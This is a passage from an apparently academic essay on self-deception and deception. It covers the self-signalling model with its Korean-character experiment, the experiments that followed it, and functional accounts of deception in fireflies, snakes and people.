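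Ariela Lazar objects in her commentary that this confuses two things. People may not know which of their reasons moved them. Someone who refuses to help a friend may wonder whether he was being selfish or wanted the friend to learn a lesson, but he does recognise that refusing was in his own interest. Similarly, she argues, if the participants shifted their tolerance to get a good result, they must have recognised at some level that they were doing so. This seems right for most deliberate actions, but it is less certain in cold water, where nobody can easily feel the difference between enduring more pain and reaching the limit later. Quattrone and Tversky suggest that the denials were easier to believe because people commonly think pain thresholds are not under voluntary control.

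The participants who admitted trying had the same motive as the others but no false belief about what they did, so on all three accounts they did not deceive themselves about it. Their admissions show that people in this situation can notice the attempt, which makes it a little more plausible that the others noticed too, at some level. But those who admitted it may have worked it out only when the experimenter asked. Some of the deniers may also have known that they had tried and preferred not to say so, in which case they were lying to the experimenter rather than deceiving themselves.

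Let v be the statement that the voice is the participant's own, and t the statement that she tried to change her tolerance. Both are true. The accounts then describe a participant who sincerely denies them as follows:

| Account | She denies that the voice is hers | She denies having tried |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | B_A v ∧ B_A ¬v | B_A t ∧ B_A ¬t |
| Deflationary | B_A ¬v, and a bodily reaction that is not a belief | B_A ¬t |
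| Revisionist | B_A v ∧ B_A B_A ¬v | B_A t ∧ B_A B_A ¬t |

The traditional and revisionist accounts both require the hidden belief in v or t, so Mele's objections count against both readings. Neither experiment tested whether anyone intended to deceive herself, though the traditional account also requires that intention.

Four later experiments give the deflationary account slight support. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told participants that speed at tracking dots was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence, then had them track dots as fast as they could. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise figures. We would expect this if people deceive themselves by interpreting unclear evidence to suit their wishes. But precise figures might also make it harder to keep an unwelcome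 belief out of mind, so someone who thinks self-deception involves hidden beliefs can accept the result too.

### What people say to themselves

A person's silent thoughts may not settle what she believes. Van Fraassen describes a man walking down the street, deep in an imaginary argument with Mme. X, who told him that morning that he is deceiving himself if he thinks he still loves her. In his head he explains at length that she has misunderstood him, that he is just preoccupied with work, and that his feelings have never changed. Nobody can hear him, so he has no one to impress. If sincere speech is ever good evidence of belief, this should be. Yet he is "sounding like a cheap lawyer", twisting the facts for a client without integrity before a judge who lets everything pass. He half realises that he will never say most of it aloud.

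Van Fraassen uses the story against people who doubt that literal self-deception is possible. If they take the man's silent speech as evidence of what he thinks, they must accept that the shoddy arguments are his own and that he is deceiving only himself. Otherwise, they must stop inferring people's beliefs from what they sincerely say, and be sceptical about almost everybody's thoughts, including their own. Van Fraassen finds this second option unappealing.

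A less drastic response is to trust silent speech about as much as a witness with a stake in the case. People normally take a statement as evidence of belief when the speaker gains nothing by making it. The man in the street has no audience, but his silent speech still benefits him by relieving him of an accusation. Ana would gain a quieter week. Silent speech is also mainly preparation for speaking aloud, as van Fraassen says. If Ana thinks "Friday is fine" on her way to work, she may believe it, only believe that she believes it, or be rehearsing what she will tell Ben.

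## A model with three levels of belief in one person

At a gathering over sherry, a doctoral student told her friends that she would finish her dissertation within the year. She had been on the programme for about six years and had nothing to show for it. "Are you kidding, you're never going to finish it," a friend said with a smile, and she threw a full glass of sherry over him.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, one of whom saw this happen, suggest two interpretations. The student may have been convinced that she would finish. She had made no progress to reassure her, but she had often heard herself say that she would finish, and she may have assumed that she wouldn't say so unless it were true. Or she may have known that her prospects were poor and felt compelled to claim the opposite, almost as a ritual. In that case, she threw the sherry because her friend had said aloud what she already suspected.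 Their model explains both possibilities with a single mechanism.

### Deep, stated and experienced belief

The model divides belief into three levels:

- Deep belief drives what a person does, including what she says.
- Stated belief is what she expresses, in words or by some other act.
- Experienced belief is what she infers about her deep belief from having expressed it. It determines how she feels afterwards.

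If a person's stated belief differs from her deep belief, she has attempted to deceive herself. The attempt succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief comes to match what she said.

The student's experienced belief is second-order, because it is a belief about her own deep belief. Let d be the statement that she will finish within the year, and suppose that deep down she believes she will not. On the first interpretation, she believes ¬d but also believes that she believes d (B ¬d ∧ B B d), which is the mismatch in the revisionist account. On the second, her words do not convince her and she remains unsure what she believes. Positive introspection fails on both interpretations, since she believes ¬d without believing that she believes it.

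Inferring what she deeply believes can reassure her about the dissertation only if she trusts her own judgement. That trust is an assumption of the model, in which her deep belief is her best reading of the evidence. Finding out what she believes is therefore also a way to find out what is likely to happen.

Placing the beliefs on different levels deals with the static paradox only if people cannot discover their deep beliefs by introspection. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec assume that they mostly cannot. They also describe a patient who, after a stroke in the right half of his brain, seemed unaware of things on his left. When researchers asked him whether a target was present, he said "no" very quickly if it was on his left. He said "no" much more slowly if there was no target, apparently because he was still searching. The quick denials suggest that he had noticed the target on the left and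 so had no reason to search elsewhere. This is better evidence of a hidden belief than a skin response, because he controlled both the word and its timing. But he was one patient with brain damage, so the finding may not apply to healthy people like the student at the sherry party.

### Good news about oneself

In *Decision analysis from a neo-Calvinist point of view*, Prelec (2013) distinguishes the utility of a choice's consequences from its diagnostic utility, the pleasure or pain of learning something about oneself. The two can conflict. In an example from *A Response to Prelec*, someone who has given up smoking considers having just one cigarette, which he would enjoy despite disliking what it revealed about him.

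The total utility of an act is the sum of the two kinds:

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ_θ v(θ) Pr(θ | x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the act, such as saying "I will finish".
- θ (theta) is a characteristic that matters to the person, that she cannot observe by introspection and that her acts may reveal. θ° is its actual value.
- u(x, θ°) is outcome utility, the satisfaction that x would bring if it simply happened to her without her choosing it.
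- v(θ) is how pleasant or painful it would be to discover that the characteristic has the value θ.
- Pr(θ | x) is the probability she gives to θ after seeing herself do x.
- Σ_θ adds up the terms for all possible values of θ.
- λ (lambda) is the weight of diagnostic utility. If it is zero, she cares only about outcomes.

Strictly, diagnostic utility is the change in her view of herself, so the equation should subtract the value of her initial view. It omits this amount, which is the same whatever she does.

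Suppose the student thinks there is an even chance that, deep down, she expects to finish. Discovering that she does would be worth 10 to her, discovering that she does not would be worth 0, and λ is 1. In fact, she does not expect to finish. She would lose 2 by claiming that she will, because her friends may hold her to it. Someone who did expect to finish would lose 2 by denying that she would. Whether the student makes the claim depends on what she would conclude from hearing herself make it.

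When the hidden characteristic is a belief, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec replace v(θ) with u(x, θ). Their example is a husband who has noticed signs that his wife is having an affair but is unsure how he interprets them. Here θ is the probability he assigns, deep down, to the affair, and news about θ is good or bad because of what it leads him to expect.

The second half of the formula resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. That theory gives a person's deep belief no separate role, but here it affects the choice through the first term. The more firmly a person believes the unwelcome truth, the more she must want good news before she will deny it.

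### Taking one's own word for it

The equation does not say how to calculate Pr(θ | x). Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offer two rules.

Under the face-value rule, the student interprets her own words as if she cared only about outcomes. After doing x, she gives a positive probability to θ only if no alternative y has a higher outcome utility for a person with that θ, so that u(x, θ) ≥ u(y, θ) for every y. Someone who cared only about outcomes would say she expected to finish only if she did expect to, so the student concludes that she expects to finish.

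Under the rational rule, she knows that she also wants good news. The condition becomes V(x, θ) ≥ V(y, θ), which uses total utility instead of outcome utility. She sees that she would have said "I will finish" whatever she believed, so she learns nothing from the statement and her probability stays at 0.5.

| Rule | Value of "I will finish" | Value of "I won't finish" |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value | −2 + 10 = 8 | 0 |
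| Rational | −2 + 5 = 3 | 0 |

She makes the claim in both cases. Under the rational rule, she does not believe it. But if she said "I won't finish," she would believe that, because nobody would say it to cheer herself up. Making the claim lets her avoid that admission.

The two rules give different answers to the dynamic paradox, in which knowing about the plan defeats it. Under the face-value rule, the student does not know about the plan, because the part of her that interprets what she says is unaware of the motive for saying it. Under the rational rule, she knows about the plan and is not deceived, but she has a reason to go ahead anyway. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec say that the paradox disappears once the choice of words and the inference from them are consistent with each other, as they are in both cases.

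It is doubtful whether the second case is deception, because the student ends up as uncertain as before, and the intentional definition requires causing a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan's wider scheme covers the case because it includes keeping someone from acquiring a true belief. The student would have learned what she thinks of her prospects by admitting it, and she avoids learning it.

The lasting uncertainty may also explain the sherry. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that if self-deception were only a bias, self-deceivers could be comfortable in their false beliefs. They compare the ritual statement to political correctness, under which people repeat an official opinion because even a small departure from it would be revealing. Their argument is weaker against Mele's version of the bias account, because a student who believed she would finish but had doubts could also be hurt by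 a friend's remark.

The same equations would fit two people, an actor whose motives are hidden and an interpreter who judges them from what the actor does. The actor wants a better verdict than he deserves, and the interpreter wants only to be accurate. Johnston complained that Davidson's theory turns one person into several, and the same complaint could be made here. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call the two parts modules and admit that any talk of "selves" is speculative. The actor module seems to need considerable intelligence, since it must predict the interpreter's conclusions. A simpler mechanism that might produce the same behaviour is that people learn to repeat remarks that have made them feel better.

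They also suggest why a mind might keep its own motives from itself. A doctoral student must work for years before anyone rewards her, so she has to reward herself for progress, and an inner judge who sees only her actions is harder to sway with excuses. The biologist Robert Trivers had proposed instead that people are unaware of their motives because this makes them better at deceiving others. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that the later version of his theory neglects whether self-deceivers' statements are credible. Trivers's self-deceiver is untroubled by her ignorance, whereas the student is interested in her own words because she worries about what she may really think.

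### One hundred Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton University students who were unfamiliar with Korean. In the first phase, the students classified each of 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A classification was correct if it matched the choice of most members of an earlier group. Students earned 2 cents for each correct classification but received no feedback. People agreed to some extent in their classifications. For example, they tended to see characters with circles as female.

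In the second phase, the same characters appeared in a new order. Before seeing each one, participants had to guess whether it would be male or female, which they had no way of knowing. They then saw it, classified it again and gave a new confidence rating. Correct guesses and correct classifications each earned 2 cents. The three best participants in each of two groups also earned a bonus of $40, based on the accuracy of their classifications in one group and of their guesses in the other. The experimenters called these guesses anticipations.

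Suppose a participant has guessed "male" and the character looks female. She can admit that her guess was wrong, or decide that the character looks fairly male. The second answer cannot change whether her guess was right, because the earlier group has already settled what is correct. It can only make her feel that she is doing well, and she loses 2 cents by giving it if her first impression was right.

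### When the flattering answer is the only one

Let a be the value of a correct guess and c the value of a correct classification, both including any effect on the chance of winning the bonus. After she has guessed "male", the rewards are:

| | Character is male | Character is female |
|---|---|---|
| She classifies it as male | a + c | 0 |
| She classifies it as female | a | c |

Let θ_M and θ_F be the probabilities she assigns, deep down, to the character being male and female. The difference in outcome utility between the two answers is c(θ_M − θ_F). The value of the guess cancels out, because no classification can change whether the guess was right. If she cared only about outcomes, she would answer "male" whenever θ_M was above one half.

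Diagnostic utility adds a second term. Write E(θ_M | male) for the deep belief that she would infer, on average, from seeing herself answer "male", and E(θ_M | female) for what she would infer from answering "female". She answers "male" if

c(θ_M − θ_F) + λa[E(θ_M | male) − E(θ_M | female)] > 0

Confirming answers should therefore become more common as the stake in the guess rises, and less common as the stake in the classification rises.

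Suppose that a is four times c, that λ is 0.25, and that every value of θ_M is equally likely before she sees the character. By the formula, she answers "male" whenever θ_M is above 0.25 under either rule. Under the face-value rule, she thinks she answers "male" only when θ_M is above 0.5, so she infers an average of 0.75. Under the rational rule, she knows the threshold is 0.25, so she infers an average of only 0.625. She gives the same answer under both rules, but the comfort she gets from it differs.

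As λ rises, the bar falls until she confirms every guess. Under the rational rule, this happens as follows:

1. If she always answers "male" after guessing "male", the answer carries no information, and E(θ_M | male) stays at 0.5.
2. The answer "female" would be an admission that only someone certain of having guessed wrong would make, so E(θ_M | female) is 0.
3. The person with most reason to answer "female" is one who is certain, deep down, that the character is female (θ_M = 0 and θ_F = 1). Even she answers "male" if c(0 − 1) + λa(0.5 − 0) > 0.
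4. Rearranged, this is λ > 2c/a.

Above this threshold she makes the flattering statement every time, although it changes no belief. With a four times c, the threshold is 0.5.

The second step depends on an assumption about how she would interpret an answer she never gives. The exact threshold also depends on a simplification by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, who assume that "male" is as convincing a sign of a male character as "female" is of a female one. This assumption fits the face-value rule, but in this extreme case "male" convinces her of nothing and "female" would convince her completely. Their unsimplified equation also includes the satisfaction of having classified correctly, which makes an admission more attractive. The threshold is then 2c/(a − c), or two thirds in the example, and it exists only if a is greater than c. So the result holds when people have much more at stake in the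 guess, but someone who cared more about classifying correctly would sometimes admit a mistake.

### What the students did

There were three answers for each character: the first classification, the guess and the second classification. The table shows the four possible patterns for a character first classified as male, and the percentages include the same patterns with the sexes reversed.

| Pattern | The three answers | Classification bonus | Anticipation bonus |
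|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Male, male, male | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Honest | Male, female, male | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Self-deceptive | Male, female, female | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Inconsistent | Male, male, female | 11.7% | 8.6% |

In a self-deceptive trial, the participant changes her mind and makes her guess look right. In an inconsistent trial, she changes her mind and makes a good guess look wrong. Nobody has a motive to do that, so inconsistent trials show how often people change their minds by chance. Self-deceptive trials were more common than inconsistent ones by 6.6 percentage points with the classification bonus and by 14.8 points with the anticipation bonus.

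To find out who was responsible, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested whether each participant's guesses predicted her second classifications after controlling for her first ones. The effect was significant at the 5% level for 53% of participants with the classification bonus and 73% with the anticipation bonus. At the 0.1% level the figures were 27% and 45%, though this difference between the bonus groups was not significant at the usual level. Thirty participants met the 0.1% standard (the "high" group), another 20 met only the 5% standard (the "moderate" group), and 35 met neither.

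The moderate group confirmed 63% of their guesses and the high group 76%, compared with 53% for the rest. The high group was the most accurate in the first phase, at 66.2%, but fell to 62.8% in the second, while the others hardly changed.

If people discount their own flattering answers when they give too many of them, confidence should be highest at moderate levels of self-deception. Average confidence was 3.32 in the moderate group, 2.92 in the high group and 3.08 among the rest. This is the predicted order, but the differences were not significant. Other comparisons gave clearer support. Among the 50 participants who showed self-deception, those who confirmed more of their guesses were less confident (a correlation of −0.40). The moderate group became more confident after confirming a guess, but the high group did not. The high group also lost some confidence after admitting a wrong guess,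 as we would expect of people who confirm mainly to avoid an admission. In a curve fitted to all participants, the gain in confidence was largest at a confirmation rate of about 65%.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that the two groups differ in awareness. They reason that a person can overlook being right on 60% of random guesses, but is unlikely to overlook being right on 75%. This is plausible, but they inferred awareness from the confirmation rate and did not measure it. Some of the changes in confidence are also significant only in one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction.

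### Noise, habit and a second look

Random error cannot explain the main result. Someone who forgot her first answer, or answered carelessly, would reverse it equally often whether the guess had agreed with it or contradicted it. Participants reversed their first classification 40% of the time when the guess had contradicted it and 22% of the time when the guess had agreed with it. With the anticipation bonus, the figures were 49% and 16%. Both groups reversed almost equally often overall (30% and 32% of all trials), so the anticipation bonus affected which answers participants reversed much more than how many.

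A habit of repeating one's last answer is harder to rule out. A participant who has just answered "male" may answer "male" again without any wish to have been right. The difference between the two bonuses does not exclude this, because with the anticipation bonus a classification was worth only 2 cents, which gave participants less reason to look carefully and more reason to repeat themselves. In the high group, confirming answers were unusually fast, accuracy fell in the second phase and confidence did not rise, but bored people might show the same pattern. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that these participants were not careless, but their evidence is accuracy in the first phase, before anyone had made a guess. The moderate group's rise in confidence fits self-deception better than boredom, though it is one of the weaker results.

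Participants' deep beliefs may also have changed. The experiment uses the first classification to measure deep belief, but a person who looks again at an ambiguous figure, hoping to see something male in it, may find it. Her deep belief would then have changed along with what she said, and Mele's account would describe her well. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec counter that a second look should take longer, whereas the high group confirmed their guesses quickly. They also found little sign that participants reclassified the more ambiguous characters more often. Neither point rules out a second look in the moderate group.

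More recent work on perception supports the idea that rewards can change what people report without changing what they see. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, asked 20 people to follow two moving dots with their eyes and say which was faster. A correct answer earned 10 cents for one dot and 1 cent for the other. The reports shifted towards the better-paid dot by an average of 1.75, but the eye movements, which normally agree closely with perceived speed, shifted by only 0.04 on the same scale. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* reaches a similar conclusion about line lengths. In terms of the model, stated belief changed and deep belief did not. But these participants, unlike the Princeton students, had a financial reason to favour one answer. A person who is unsure which dot was faster should name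 the one that pays more, so this gap between report and perception does not require self-deception.

Wolf and colleagues also found that people who looked at different parts of an ambiguous picture tended to see different things in it. The Princeton students could look wherever they liked, so a student who had guessed "female" could have looked for circles.

### Later tests

According to *Self-deception beyond speculation*, a review of the experimental research, proposals about self-deception are not always tested in studies. Nobody seems to have published an exact replication of the Korean-character experiment. Rossi-Goldthorpe, Leong and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence*, with 663 people recruited online. Participants saw 80 images that each blended a face and a scene, and judged which was stronger. They then judged the same images again, but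 before each one they saw a partner's bet on it. When the bet was right, half the participants earned extra money and the other half lost money. The bets were right exactly half the time, so they gave no information about the images.

Participants tended to agree with a collaborator's bets and disagree with a competitor's. A habit of repeating their last answer cannot explain this, since the bets were not their own and those with a competitor moved away from them. This also makes the motive in the Princeton experiment somewhat more credible. But participants may have thought that a collaborator was more likely to be right, in which case following the bets was an ordinary mistake about evidence. In the learning model that Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues fitted to the answers, people with a collaborator did start with more trust in the bets.

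Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues took their definition of a self-deceptive answer from Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, but they count every change in the favourable direction without subtracting changes in the other. These changes were most common for images that were half face and half scene. People would also change their minds about those images most often by chance, so this does not show by itself that ambiguity encourages self-deception. Participants who scored high on a paranoia questionnaire made more of these changes and were more confident in them. In the fitted model, self-deception was associated with a sense that one's own judgements were unreliable. This agrees with the self-signalling model in one respect, since people who are unsure of their own view have more to learn from what they say.

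The Princeton students never learned their results, so the experiment could not show whether their self-deception would have survived the truth. Two other studies suggest that it might have faded. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who had access to the answers on one test overestimated their scores on later tests without them. Those most prone to self-deception predicted an average of 6.58 on the second test and scored 4.84, but by the fourth the gap was no longer significant (5.74 against 5.11). *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* reports that inflated predictions persisted when bad feedback was ambiguous and disappeared when it was real. A doctoral student receives mostly ambiguous feedback while her funding lasts.

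## Deception without an intention to deceive

On the intentional definition, the Ana who names early dates out of habit deceives nobody, because she does not intend to mislead. Yet biologists readily say that female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* deceive males of another genus, *Photinus*, though these females have no such intention either, and presumably no beliefs about what anyone believes. *Photinus* males flash as they fly, and females of their own kind flash back from the ground. A *Photuris* female gives the same reply, and when a male comes down to mate, she eats him.

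They mean functional deception, in which the behaviour or trait that misleads has the function of misleading, whether or not anyone intends it to. To apply the idea to Ana, Clara has to know what gives a behaviour a function.

### Where a function comes from

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On what philosophers call the etiological account, only the pumping is its function, because the pumping explains why animals have hearts and the noise does not. A tool's function usually comes from somebody's intention, so a screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody ever takes it out of the box. The function of an organism's trait comes from natural selection.

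Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use this account to define deception for people and other organisms alike. M, which may be an action, a body shape or a spoken sentence, is deceptive if and only if:

- M has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing someone from acquiring a particular piece of information.
- M does lead to a misinformative state.

The second condition still requires deception to succeed. Lies need no separate treatment, because the liar's intention gives her statement its function. Artiga and Paternotte's example is Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with "that woman", which deceived the people who believed him.

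The fourth Ana's habit is neither inherited nor planned, so neither natural selection nor intention accounts for it. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, adopts a broader theory of functions, on which a trait's function is whatever natural selection "or some comparable selection process" recently favoured it for. He mentions cultural adaptation and simple trial and error. Learning by reward is similar. If Ana names an early date, gets the work and therefore does the same next time, the reward has selected the habit, even if she doesn't know why it works.

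### Harm and benefit

Most biologists define deception differently. They require that a signal carry false information, that the sender benefit and, usually, that the receiver lose by responding. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the first requirement precise. The information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

where P(q) is the probability of q before the signal and P(q | m) its probability afterwards. Suppose a flash raises the probability that a *Photinus* female is waiting from 0.1 to 0.8. It then carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits, in favour of that state. If a *Photuris* female sent it, the state does not obtain, and the signal carries misinformation.

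If false information were enough for deception, every error would count as deception, so this definition uses costs and benefits to exclude errors. Artiga and Paternotte think it also excludes too many other cases, because some deception involves no signal. On one widely used definition, a signal works because the receiver has evolved to respond to it, but an insect that looks like a twig is safest when a bird does not respond at all. *Deception as mimicry*, a later defence of the functional theory, argues that game-theoretic models have encouraged the wrong kind of definition, partly by emphasising deceptive signals.

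The bird may also lose very little if there are plenty of other insects to eat. And people sometimes deceive at their own expense. In a study of white lies by Erat and Gneezy, a fair number of participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot.

Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that harms itself by deceiving others, so they use hypothetical examples. In one, a mutation enables a few members of a group to detect an elusive predator, and they warn the others with the existing alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that does not quite suit the danger but is better than staying, while the caller makes itself easier to catch. Artiga and Paternotte call this altruistic deception. One could also say that the call now means "one of the two predators is near", in which case it is true. They reply that the animals still flee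 as they would from the original predator, but an animal could do that while knowing that the call covers both. Human white lies are better evidence against the harm-and-benefit definition, at least if people and animals should share one definition.

### Dilated pupils

Krstić describes deception with three variables: a behaviour M, a context C and a result F. His example is the western hog-nosed snake, which turns over and plays dead when a predator threatens it.

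1. In this context, playing dead has the result that predators leave.
2. It produces this result by misleading them.
3. Its function in this context is to mislead.
4. Partly because of this function, it contributes to misleading the predators.

Only the last two conditions define deception. The others help to explain why the snake behaves as it does. In people, the result and the function can diverge, because a person may aim at the result without knowing how she achieves it.

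Women in Renaissance Venice put extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, in their eyes to dilate their pupils, because people considered large pupils beautiful. Krstić cites modern studies which found that people's pupils dilate most when they look at someone who arouses them. He concludes that large pupils looked attractive because they gave a false impression of sexual interest. The women intended to look beautiful, but they could not have intended to give this impression, since nobody knew about the effect.

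This closely parallels the firefly, which gets her meal without knowing that her flash misleads. The parallel depends on the psychology being right, though. If people just liked large dark eyes, as they might like a good haircut, the extract would have misled nobody about anything relevant. Krstić also needs a historical claim, that the custom lasted because of the false impression, and the studies are only about how pupils work.

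### Keys, twigs and early dates

Mele mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on a desk, and he counted this as deception. Krstić disagrees. Mele wanted his son to believe the keys were there, so the belief was not an accident, but he wanted to inform him, so its falsity was a mistake. The distinction between accidents and mistakes comes from J. L. Austin. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he thinks it is his own makes a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey, but it moves as he fires and he hits the neighbour's, that is an accident. Neither outcome is what the action was for, so misleading someone by accident or by mistake is not functional deception.

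Artiga and Paternotte treat alarm calls in the same way. When a capuchin monkey calls because it wrongly thinks a predator is near, it causes a false belief, but such calls persist because they are accurate often enough. Subordinate capuchins also give the call when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. Krstić would say the same call has a different function in that context.

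People, including Mele, use "deceive" for innocent mistakes. Krstić answers that people also say "my memory deceived me", which nobody takes literally. Mele used this ordinary sense of the word to escape the paradoxes of self-deception, but if Krstić is right, that sense covers too much.

The twig-like insect is an easy case for the functional account. A bird that looks straight at it and sees a twig has a false representation, and a bird that never notices it lacks information. Earlier insects survived because their shape had these effects on birds, so the shape has the function of producing these effects, and the insect does not need beliefs of any order.

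Habitual Ana is harder. Suppose she believes that the report will be ready by Friday, believes that she believes it, and wants Ben to believe it because she takes it to be true. Every layer is sincere, and all of them match those of the honestly mistaken Ana. On the functional account she still deceives Ben if the habit persists because early dates give people false expectations. But an early date might win her work in other ways:

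- Clients may know that everyone in the trade names the best possible date, and add two weeks to it. Her date then misleads none of them.
- They may take the date as a sign of enthusiasm, and would hire her even if they knew that she would be late. Some of them end up with a false belief, but it does not bring her the work. It is a side effect, like the noise of the heart.

Ana's habit has the function of misleading only if clients choose her because they expect the report on Friday, and would otherwise have gone to a colleague with a more careful estimate. In that case she deceives Ben too, even if he never had any work to give her. Krstić notes that a snake playing dead can fool animals that were never going to eat it, and he counts this as deception because the behaviour still has the same function.

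Someone who reserves "deception" for intentional acts can call all this unintentional misleading. There is still a good reason to distinguish habitual Ana from the honestly mistaken Ana. When the colleague's promise turns out to be worthless, the honestly mistaken Ana has a reason to trust him less next time. Habitual Ana gets more work for being wrong, so we should expect her to keep erring on the early side.

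### Functional self-deception

Krstić applies the same idea to self-deception. A person deceives herself about p by behaving in a certain way if and only if:

- She behaves in this way because of a desire, an emotion or an interest, or as part of a strategy that she may be unaware of.
- The function of the behaviour in that context is to mislead.
- She is "not being herself", meaning that she does not normally behave like this in such a context.
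- Partly because of the function, she ends up misled about whether p.

A self-deceiver need not intend to deceive herself or believe both p and ¬p, so the two paradoxes do not arise. The definition still allows such an intention or such a pair of beliefs. If someone did manage to deceive herself on purpose, her intention would supply the function.

Sid, who decides that Roz is playing hard to get, meets the definition if he interprets refusals this way only when they come from her. The cartoon character Johnny Bravo doesn't meet it, because he takes every woman's rejection for flirting. He is convinced that he is irresistible, so he is applying his usual reasoning to a false premise.

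Habitual Ana looks more like Johnny Bravo than like Sid, since she always estimates this way. She may therefore deceive Ben without deceiving herself. Krstić could disagree, because he allows that people may regularly deceive themselves in certain situations, and he asks how they would have reasoned without the motive. If Ana judged other people's deadlines accurately and was too optimistic only about her own, he would have some reason to say that she also deceives herself.

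The account gives no clear verdict on the case in which Ana left her colleague's message unopened. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić calls it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead, which covers Sid's case. But he admits that this is less clear when someone merely ignores unpleasant truths. People may look away from an unpleasant sight as an involuntary response to stress, and that response need not have the function of misleading anyone. Ana's avoidance might be similar. Mele's account doesn't depend on settling this question, because it is about bias rather than function.

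### Are functions definite enough?

Ana habitually names an early date, so the client expects the report by then and gives her the work. All three steps help explain why the habit persists. A critic can therefore ask why its function should be to mislead rather than to win work.

Krstić answers that a trait's function is the nearest effect for which selection favoured it, and that any later effect is a result. Winning work is then a result of misleading. He accepts the surprising consequence that the heart's function is to beat and that circulating the blood is a result. Artiga and Paternotte, whose definition he builds on, say the heart's function is to pump blood. Defenders of the approach who disagree about the heart are unlikely to agree easily about the function of a habit of making promises.

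The rule is also hard to apply. Someone could say that the nearest effect of Ana's habit is that the client hears a confident answer, and then the false expectation and the work would both be results of that effect. Krstić needs a reason to treat the false expectation as the nearest effect.

A more promising reply is that a trait can have several functions along a chain, and we need only ask whether misleading is one of them. Clara can then ask whether the habit would have lasted if it had misled nobody but kept its other effects. For the twig-like insect, the answer is clearly no. For Ana, it depends on her clients. Perhaps half of them believed her dates and the other half liked her confidence. Misleading would then be part of what keeps the habit going, and it seems better to accept that functions come in degrees than to insist on a single one.

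Some critics object that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function, because the animals they fool evolve ways to detect them. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait needs only a recent history of selection to have a function, and that it can be an adaptation without spreading to a whole population. Only a minority of male scorpion flies, for instance, imitate females to obtain the insects that other males offer as courtship gifts.

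A behaviour cannot have a function by selection the first time it occurs, because such a function depends on the behaviour's history. If Ana's first early date was merely careless, it was an innocent error, and the same words became deceptive only after years of reward. People judge habits in much the same way. They excuse a shopkeeper who once gives too little change, but become suspicious if his mistakes always favour him and he never looks into them.

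### Does too much count as deception?

Krstić counts as deceptive some behaviour that many people would not. One example is a job candidate who follows the common advice not to be herself and plays the perfect academic in an interview. She may intend only to get the job. But few people with doctorates obtain permanent academic posts, so the competition favours candidates who make committees overestimate them, and Krstić concludes that the performance has the function of misleading. Another example is make-up so subtle that the wearer seems to have none on.

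One objection to counting interview behaviour as deception is that everyone knows an interview is a performance. Krstić answers that the performance is supposed to indicate real qualities, such as patience, which the candidate may not have. He also considers the complaint that his argument is circular, since he uses such cases to support his definition and the definition to classify the cases. He replies that rival theories of animal deception also count such cases as deception, and that some animals likewise exaggerate what they have, with colouring that makes their horns look bigger. This removes the circularity, but those theories leave intentions out from the start, so their agreement cannot show that deception in people doesn't require intention.

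Another problem is that a half-truth can carry misinformation by Skyrms's measure without being deceptive. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and everyone in a population uses the same signal for two of them. The signal raises the probability of each of the two from 1/3 to 1/2. Whichever of them is actual, the signal has raised the probability of the other, so it carries misinformation. But nobody would call it deceptive if all the receivers knew how people used it. The functional account handles this case well, since the signal persists because of the information it gives receivers, and the misinformation is incidental.

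Krstić's "Hanna" case is a more serious problem for him. Hanna normally jumps to conclusions about people's behaviour, and if she did so now, she would wrongly conclude that her partner was having an affair. Because she badly wants this to be false, she examines the evidence carefully and arrives at the true and well-supported belief that he is faithful. Krstić says she has deceived herself. She is not being herself, and she is misled about why she reasoned as she did and how she would normally reason.

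Krstić's claim that Hanna deceived herself about the affair is hard to accept. She may well have a false belief about her own motives, but careful reasoning usually leads people to the truth, and an unusual motive for reasoning carefully does not give the reasoning the function of misleading her. Krstić infers that function mainly because Hanna acts out of character for a reason. That is a useful warning sign, but people also act out of character when they try hard to get something right.

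### Deceiving oneself to deceive others better

A liar may give herself away by looking guilty, and it takes effort to keep what she believes apart from what she wants others to believe. She would avoid both problems if she believed her own story. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued in 2011 that this is why self-deception evolved.

Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, finds it plausible that self-deception supports the deception of others, but thinks von Hippel and Trivers describe this inconsistently. Suppose Ana begins by lying to Ben about the report (B_A ¬p ∧ I_A B_B p). Over time she talks herself into believing p. Once she succeeds, she no longer satisfies the clause ¬B_A p, and she no longer intends to give Ben a false belief. She is only passing on her own distorted view. The better the self-deception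 works, the less deception of others there is for it to support. According to Wehofsits, von Hippel and Trivers avoid a contradiction only by switching between two meanings of "interpersonal deception", one conscious and one not.

Ana may still be to blame. Wehofsits compares her to a drunk driver, who is responsible for what happens on the road because he is responsible for drinking. But Wehofsits thinks that misleading someone unintentionally is normally less serious than deceiving them, and that a theory should keep the two distinct.

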